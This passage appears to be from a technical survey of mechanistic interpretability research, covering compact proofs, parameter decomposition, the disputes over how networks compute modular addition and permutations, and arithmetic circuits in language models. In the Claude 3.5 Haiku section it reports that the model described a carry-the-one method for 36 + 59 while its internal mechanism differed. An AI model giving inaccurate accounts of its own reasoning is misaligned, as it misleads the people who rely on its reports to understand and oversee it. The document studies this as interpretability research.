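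Seeking a compact proof discourages both wrong merging and wrong splitting. If the explanation leaves out a second mechanism that the network uses, the verifier can't confirm the network's behavior on inputs that depend on it, and the bound falls. If the explanation splits one mechanism in two, the verifier has to check separately cases that one check could have covered, which makes the proof longer. Researchers have since used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on permutations.

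### Why compact proofs are hard to scale

Whatever an explanation leaves out, a proof has to assume the worst about. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how these allowances grow:

ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + e_l

Here ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, K_l is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and e_l is the new error the explanation introduces at that layer. If K is 2 and e is 1 at every layer, the worst-case error reaches 1,023 after ten layers, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately within a single layer, the worst-case error was also orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

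A person also had to design each of their proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to build a proof from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error arises when several features drive the same neuron, so the researchers added a penalty for this to the crosscoder's training. They then tested penalised and standard crosscoders on one layer of a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron. The penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for the standard one.

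Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved upper bounds on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder to lower this bound cut it by about 90% and left 81% fewer features active. Simplicity and accuracy therefore don't always conflict, since a poor explanation can improve on both. However, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest, partly because GPT-2 is sensitive to synonyms. Ladner and Althoff had to verify each layer separately because their tools can't yet handle a full model. The circuit guarantees in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* have the same limitation.

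Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that, for wide MLPs with random weights, the average loss was predicted more efficiently by calculating how the weights transform the inputs than by running the network on random samples. Trained networks have more structure than random ones, so the method still has to be shown to work on them.

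### Training a decomposition to be simple

*Parameter decomposition* makes accuracy and simplicity part of the search for an explanation. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that might correspond to mechanisms. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) derived three requirements from the minimum description length principle. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should involve little computational machinery. They call the first requirement "faithfulness", which differs from a circuit's faithfulness score. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. It needed a lot of computation because every part was as large as the whole network. The user also had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need.

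*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts. Each one reads a single direction in a layer's input and writes a single direction to its output. A second network predicts the *causal importance* of each part on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing any amount of the part should leave the output unchanged. Training tests this by scaling each part by a random number between g and 1.

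The newest version is VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a small language model. It minimises

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_difference

where the β values set the weight of each term.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_adversarial | Changes in the output under the most damaging ablation of unimportant parts that an optimiser can find |
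| L_stochastic | Changes in the output under random ablations of those parts |
| L_importance | Having many important parts on each token |
| L_frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens |
| L_difference | A gap between the sum of the parts and the original weights |

The frequency term discourages merging unrelated jobs into one part. For each part, it equals N × log₂(1 + N), where N is the sum of gᵖ over all tokens and p is a constant. Suppose one part does two unrelated jobs, each on 50 tokens, with g at 1 on all 100. Its penalty is 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666. Two separate parts with one job each have a combined penalty of 2 × 50 × log₂ 51, or about 567, so training favours the split. The importance term alone would be the same for both versions, since each uses one part per token.

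The adversarial term discourages wrongly splitting one computation into several. Suppose a network uses one computation, θ, for all inputs, but a decomposition contains two copies of it, one for each of two kinds of input. The copies add up to 2θ, so the decomposition needs a third part, −θ, to match the original weights. On either kind of input, ablating all the supposedly unimportant parts together leaves θ, which is correct. But ablating only the unused copy leaves θ − θ = 0, which removes the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case with a separate part for every training example, which would be a lookup table with no connection to the network's real mechanisms.

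The language model that VPD was applied to has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, and the average token needed 205 of them. Some computations in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so an analysis that treated each head as a unit would have divided them.

The short description loses a good deal of accuracy. With only the important parts left in, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better than *transcoders* (sparse networks that stand in for MLP blocks) when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives were matched.

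The protection against wrong splitting is also incomplete. The decomposition held up moderately well when the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging ablation, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, so some combinations of parts judged unimportant clearly do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. Requiring too much could rule out good decompositions, because an optimiser can exploit faint interference from parts that normally do almost nothing.

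The method can also leave separate mechanisms wrongly merged. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs in some decompositions that a single part did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also expects the method to struggle with circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. Separating them would not reduce the frequency term, since each resulting part would be active as often as the original.

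VPD minimises a description of the weights a network uses, which is only a stand-in for a description of its computation. Two parts can each be simple and still combine in a complicated way when they feed the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues say the field has no general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and leave finding one as an open problem.

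## Worked case: networks trained on modular addition and permutations

Since 2023, researchers have given several conflicting explanations for the same kinds of small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. These networks should be easy to explain, because researchers can run them on every possible input.

*Modular addition* is the arithmetic of a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The number of hours is the *modulus*, and most experiments use a prime number such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers and has to output their modular sum.

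A *permutation* is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards. One shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some single shuffle, which the network must predict. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, together called S5, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

Both tasks involve a *group*, a set in which any two members combine into another member and every combination can be undone. The dispute is therefore about whether a network uses one computation for all its inputs, and also about universality, meaning whether networks trained on different groups use the same computation.

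### Two ways to add on a circle

A 2023 study led by Neel Nanda found an algorithm that researchers now call the *Clock*. For modulus p, the network places each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. The network then adds the angles of the inputs a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

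A similar formula gives the sine. Each candidate answer c gets the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the sum.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm. The *Pizza* averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The logit is

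|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the two formulas give these logits:

| Question | Clock: right answer | Clock: runner-up | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

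The Clock separates the answers equally well for every pair of numbers. The Pizza can't compute 10 + 4, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. Its advantage is that it needs only absolute values. Neurons with a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative values with zero, can compute those easily, but multiplication, which the Clock needs, is harder for them.

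Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. They classed the first as a Clock and the second as a Pizza. When they isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

The Pizza circles together are better described as one general mechanism with several copies than as a set of special mechanisms, because every circle runs the same computation at a different frequency and the network adds up their logits on every input. A single circle does look like a special mechanism. With only one circle left, the second network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%, since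 numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

### One algorithm for every group

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. It uses a *representation*, which assigns each member of the group a matrix so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. An *irreducible* representation can't be broken down into smaller ones. For shuffles, the simplest useful one is the *sign*, which is +1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The *standard* representation of S5 uses 4 × 4 matrices.

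Their algorithm, *group composition via representations*, has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b to matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This total, the *trace*, is highest when c is the right answer.

For a clock face, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). That is twice the Clock's logit, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

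In their main S5 network, 119 of the 128 neurons dealt with the standard representation, seven with the sign representation, and two were always off. Ablating the part of the activations that encoded the product's matrix in the standard representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.8 that random guessing gives. They found the same kind of structure in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups. Which representations a network learned varied between training runs, so they concluded that universality holds only in its weak form.

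The evidence is weakest for step 2. ReLU neurons can't multiply matrices directly, and Chughtai and colleagues didn't fully explain how these neurons compute the product. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product accounted for only 11% of the variation in activations, while the two separate inputs accounted for 77%.

### Many small tests instead of one multiplication

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except for multiplying the permutations' signs (+1 or −1). Nearly every neuron responded to each input permutation with one of a few distinct values.

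Those values depended on cosets. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 5 where it is. A *coset* is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with the same shuffle. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

One of their example neurons tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to that coset. It adds one value from each row of this table:

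| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second shuffle moves the card from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two places match, the card goes from place 5 to place 1 and the values cancel. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. The ReLU passes on only positive sums, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect the negative ones. When either neuron fires, the network lowers the logits of the 24 shuffles in the coset relative to the others. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify the answer.

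More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed some clustering by coset. Removing the neurons that didn't cluster left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also argued that the earlier evidence fitted their account. They proved that the logits correlate with the traces if a network in effect counts how many cosets a candidate answer shares with the right answer.

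### What both accounts left open

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts describe real properties of the neurons, but neither is enough to determine what the network computes.

The representation account doesn't explain what the ReLUs do, and the coset account doesn't constrain the neurons' values enough. Suppose the values for place 2 in the table were −3.9 and 3.9, almost the same as for place 1. The values would still cancel only when the places matched, so the coset account would fit this neuron as well as the original one. But if one shuffle used place 1 and the other place 2, the sum would be only 0.1 in size, too small to rule out the wrong answers reliably.

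Wu and colleagues found further structure. The standard representation of S5 acts on five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place, and each shuffle simply rearranges them. They call such a collection a *ρ-set*. In the simplest case, the network has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, 25 in all. For input shuffles x and y, with y performed first, the logit of a candidate z is

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

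The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the set, and x⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes x. All neurons share the vector a. Its products with the five vectors give the five values the neurons use, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

The formula depends on the inputs and the candidate only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves the order unchanged exactly when z is right. With the five values above, the right answer scores 2 higher than the next-best answer for every pair of input shuffles, so checking one question checks all 14,400. This is unusually strong evidence of a general mechanism because it follows from the form of the computation, not from a sample of inputs.

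Real networks match the formula only approximately, so Wu and colleagues wrote a compact proof that also bounds the effect of the mismatch. They applied it to 100 networks trained on S5:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55% of networks that fit the account | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

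The 50.4% is an average of bounds that were mostly close to either 100% or 0%. In the networks that didn't fit, either the vector a varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues found many of these departures by inspecting networks where the proof had failed, so the 91.7% describes a group they identified partly after seeing the results. They don't fully understand how the other 45% work.

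All the networks they examined, including those the new account doesn't fit, had both of the older properties. The older descriptions cover more networks partly because they specify less about each one.

The 0% result doesn't refute the coset account. A partial explanation may not be enough to prove anything above 0%, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the account into a proof.

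### Why the causal tests seemed to confirm the coset account

Stander and colleagues had tested their account by intervening on the networks, and every result came out as they expected. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero. It therefore has no useful cosets, and the coset account can't be true of those networks. These are the average accuracies:

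| Intervention | Shuffles of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects differ in size but all have the same direction. Stander and colleagues had stressed the absolute-value result because the loss fell, which the representation account gave no reason to expect. A simpler explanation is that ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and in these networks the x/2 parts cancel out across neurons. Using |x| instead therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always right.

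The interventions tested for effects that the coset account predicts but that other algorithms would also produce. Running them on a network where the coset account is known to be false would have revealed this before anyone relied on the results.

### Why networks learn some representations more often

The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, the standard one and the *sign-standard* one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. The researchers expected networks to learn the two about equally often. In 50 training runs, networks learned the standard one much more often, even though the sign-standard one performs better for the same total size of weights.

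The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the sign-standard one. A complete circuit with one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors therefore needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the sign-standard one. The sign-standard circuit would use most of the neurons in a 128-neuron network. Wu and colleagues found that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the order in which networks favour them, while ranking them by matrix size doesn't.

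Chughtai and colleagues had already published the counts, so this explains a known result rather than predicting a new one. It still illustrates a risk in judging simplicity from the mathematics alone, because the two representations look equally simple mathematically, but a network needs four times as many neurons for one as for the other.

### An abstract account of Clock and Pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and 10 is the only number below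 91 in both cosets.

A prime modulus has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. These are the nearest neighbours of 0 on each:

| Frequency | Two neighbours on each side of 0 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 45, 52, 7, 14 |
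| 3 | 19, 39, 20, 40 |
| 44 | 51, 55, 4, 8 |

If the answer is 0, each circle gives high logits to 0 and to its own neighbours of 0. No neighbour appears in more than one row, so 0 gets the highest total when the network adds the logits.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies for modulus 59, or nine for modulus 5,900, are enough to give a 95% probability that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least a tenth of its own value. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, the networks usually kept perfect accuracy.

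MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings were an exception. They learned roughly n/2 frequencies for modulus n. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings sharply reduced that number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### A disc in both kinds of network

Much the same team compared the geometry of the two algorithms in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). The input to a neuron in the first layer after attention usually has the form

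cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where the *phases* φ₁ and φ₂ determine which pair of numbers the neuron responds to most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the combined inputs to those neurons form a flat disc, with each pair of numbers at its Pizza midpoint. If the phases vary independently, the inputs form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

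Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Both transformer designs from the original dispute mostly produced discs, as did the original Clock network, which they downloaded and examined. Only a design that passes the two numbers to the MLP side by side produced a torus. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

That conclusion is too strong. Their theorem assumes neurons of the form above, which excludes the Clock, so the case against the Clock depends on how well real neurons fit that form. Most fit it, but some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks had a second term that depended on a + b, as the Clock's activations do.

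How similar the two transformer designs appear also depends on the measure. By a statistical distance between the points where neurons respond most, they were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the torus design. But they were 0.78 apart on one of the measures Zhong and colleagues had used to tell Clock from Pizza, which compares how the logits respond to changes in each input. The evidence supports a common disc with some Clock-like additions in one design, rather than two unrelated algorithms or two identical ones.

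### What the abstract account gains and loses

Unlike the Clock and Pizza formulas, the abstract account predicts how many frequencies a new network will learn, including for moduli and depths that nobody has tried. The prediction could also have been wrong, because a trained network could have needed many more frequencies than predicted.

The general account leaves out how the network combines the two numbers, so it omits the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Without that factor, a reader can't predict that a Pizza circle will fail when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on it. Someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs the detailed account.

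Some of the abstract account's generality also comes from its definitions. McCracken and colleagues proved that any first-layer ReLU neuron whose inputs have the assumed wave form fires on an approximate coset. Once the inputs are known to be waves, observing that the neuron fires on an approximate coset therefore adds no information. The account's substantive claims concern the wave form and the number of frequencies.

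Even the wave form may not be universal, since Zhong and colleagues reported some networks whose embeddings formed lines or other curves instead of circles. For permutations, McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset account, which Wu and colleagues had already shown to be incomplete. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their account extends to all groups, but they tested none between the two extremes of modular addition and permutations.

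### Proofs and constructions from 2026

Several papers from 2026 bear on the dispute but don't address it directly. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. This supports the pattern Chughtai and colleagues observed. They also proved that the neuron's input and output weights align in a simple way, which matches part of the structure Wu and colleagues found in S5.

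The proof assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and that the network is trained on every possible question. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, He and colleagues also describe how the neurons combine to give the answer, extending *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). For groups such as S5, their theorem covers individual neurons but not how they work together.

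Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer a reason why circles appear. A network that adds modulo 97 could spread its answers as far apart as possible, which would take 96 dimensions. They calculate that the loss would be only slightly lower than with a circle, while the penalty on large weights favours the circle by an amount that grows with the modulus. However, their analysis starts from output weights that already lie in a plane, and many trained networks use several circles.

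*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from smooth waves, square waves or a mixture of the two also reach perfect accuracy at modular addition as they get wider. An analyst therefore can't infer even the shape of the wave that a neuron uses from perfect accuracy alone.

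## Worked case: addition in language models and moves in Othello

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, as one skill among many, so they are under less pressure to learn a single neat algorithm than a small network trained only on sums. Since 2024, researchers have explained how these models add both as a single geometric algorithm and as a large collection of narrow rules. Researchers disagree in a similar way about a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Some think it keeps track of the board and works out the legal moves from that, while others think it relies on many local rules of thumb.

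### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". These models treat small numbers as single tokens, so they produce the whole answer in one step.

Activation patching identified a simple circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the later half of the model produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Within those MLP blocks, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Around 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

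The researchers then worked out what each neuron responds to:

1. Run the model on many pairs of numbers and record the neuron's activation for each pair.
2. If the neuron promotes answers directly, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer.
3. List the prompts with the highest values.
4. List the prompts that fit a candidate rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180".
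5. Assign the rule to the neuron if the overlap between the two lists is above 0.6.

This procedure assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The rules covered ranges, remainders, digit patterns and pairs of equal numbers.

For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost answers in the nineties, another multiples of 5, and a third odd numbers. None of them identifies the answer on its own, but 95 is the only number all three boost, so it gets the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*, because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

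Ablation supported the idea. Removing all the neurons assigned to one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Removing neurons from several rules that fit the same prompt did much more damage than removing the same number from rules that didn't fit it.

The model's mistakes are harder to reconcile with the account. If the model fails when it has too few rules for a sum, its wrong answers should have fewer matching neurons than its right ones. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more. When the model was wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, but that only restates the failure in terms of neurons. The researchers also acknowledge that their set of rules is biased towards patterns they could recognise.

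### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how language models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Part of a number's representation grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a as a generalised helix:

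h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the activations. They propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
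| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | It is close to 95 or 195 |

In principle the last circle is enough to determine the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. The other circles prevent this. Suppose we measure the angle between a candidate and the correct total on each of the four circles, and score the candidate by adding the cosines of those angles. Then 95 scores 4.00, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. But 195 has the same angles as 95 and also scores 4.00, and 85 and 105 score 3.81. The straight part of the helix, which grows steadily with the number, can help rule these out.

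To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then patched in a helix reconstruction of the original number's activation. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, the top nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any set of activations.

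The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so even if it is general for addition, it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two helices to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how blocks 14 to 18 turn the helices for 36 and 59 into one for 95, and they didn't find the multiplication of coordinates that the Clock requires. A table of memorised sums could also take circular inputs and produce a circular output, so the evidence for a circular code is stronger than the evidence for rotation. They accept that the Clock could be one of several methods the models use.

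### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced its MLP blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose sparse features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. They then drew an *attribution graph*, which shows, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

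The graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". 95 is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

The researchers call the 6 + 9 feature a *lookup table* feature, because it acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model might need this intermediate step. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and fires if the total passes a cut-off. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must fire on at least one of those too. So no feature can detect a sum in a single step without also firing on other sums.

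That argument applies to ordinary neurons and to the transcoder. But many current models have *gated* MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two such inputs, so it can avoid the false alarms. Some of the lookup features might therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

Interventions on the model mostly agreed with the graph. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit expected if it had added 9 to itself. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but adding 6 to itself would have given 92. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

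A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), reports that the 6 + 9 feature is active far outside arithmetic prompts. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature also fired in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end.

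This feature is special because it covers only two of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits, but it is also general because it handles them in many kinds of text. A description of its range has to include both facts.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same two paths as before, so the model's description is poor evidence of its mechanism. The graphs also have limits, because they treat attention patterns as fixed and gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

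### Narrow neurons in a general computation

A neuron that fires when the answer is odd fits the first two accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder rule that covers half of all sums, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would place it on the circle with period 2. The accounts conflict only if the narrow neurons don't together carry out the proposed algorithm.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to the directions that carry the sum. Each fires periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. Ablating all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer only cut it to 86%.

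Ablating just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as the helix account predicts. Individually these neurons look like heuristics, but each group of neurons with the same period computes one remainder for every sum. At this layer, the bag of heuristics and the helix largely describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

The study also suggests where the missing multiplication might happen. Llama's MLP blocks are gated, so each neuron multiplies two inputs. In questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons read a different number through each input, so the multiplication combines the two numbers. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both inputs. GPT-J's MLP blocks aren't gated, so its version of this step remains unexplained.

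Two disagreements remain. Ameisen and colleagues found important features, such as one for answers that start with 9, that don't fit a small set of repeating waves. It is also unclear whether a model finds the last digit by rotation or by looking it up in a table. Comparing 36 + 59 with 37 + 58 would help settle this, because both sums are 95. If the model uses a table, removing its entry for 6 + 9 should disrupt the first sum but not the second. If it uses rotation, removing part of the circle with period 10 should affect both about equally, because the damage depends on the total angle, not the digits that produced it.

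### How widely models reuse their addition machinery

Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons, or subsets of them, to work out dates and times. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary sums, and in more than 60% of cases the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though the answer to both is March, so the model hadn't yet converted the total to a month.

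Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for heuristic neurons in three Llama models using arithmetic written in plain notation, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped most across the three formats. Llama 3 8B got some problems wrong in plain notation but right in code or words. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

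Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its activations. Their copying experiment is weaker evidence than its success rate suggests, because they copied neurons from the second half of the model, where the answer is already becoming readable. The patch may simply have supplied the right answer. The overlap between circuits and the damage from removing the shared neurons are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

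The helix's circular code, which explains much of how Llama 3.1 8B adds, may play only a minor part in the newer Gemma 4 12B. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma for the directions that control its answers to sums. The 11 directions closest to repeating waves accounted for only 23% of the causal effect, compared with 84% in Llama.

Gemma also reads sums from images. Directions found on one format, text or images, recovered only part of their effect on the other, with an average of 53% when the operation was the same. Rotating and rescaling the directions to match raised the average to 91%. The model therefore represents numbers in nearly the same arrangement for both formats, though a plain transfer test would have suggested two mechanisms. But the experiment used layer 43 of 48, after most of the calculation, so the results are better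 evidence of how the model stores its answers than of how it computes them.

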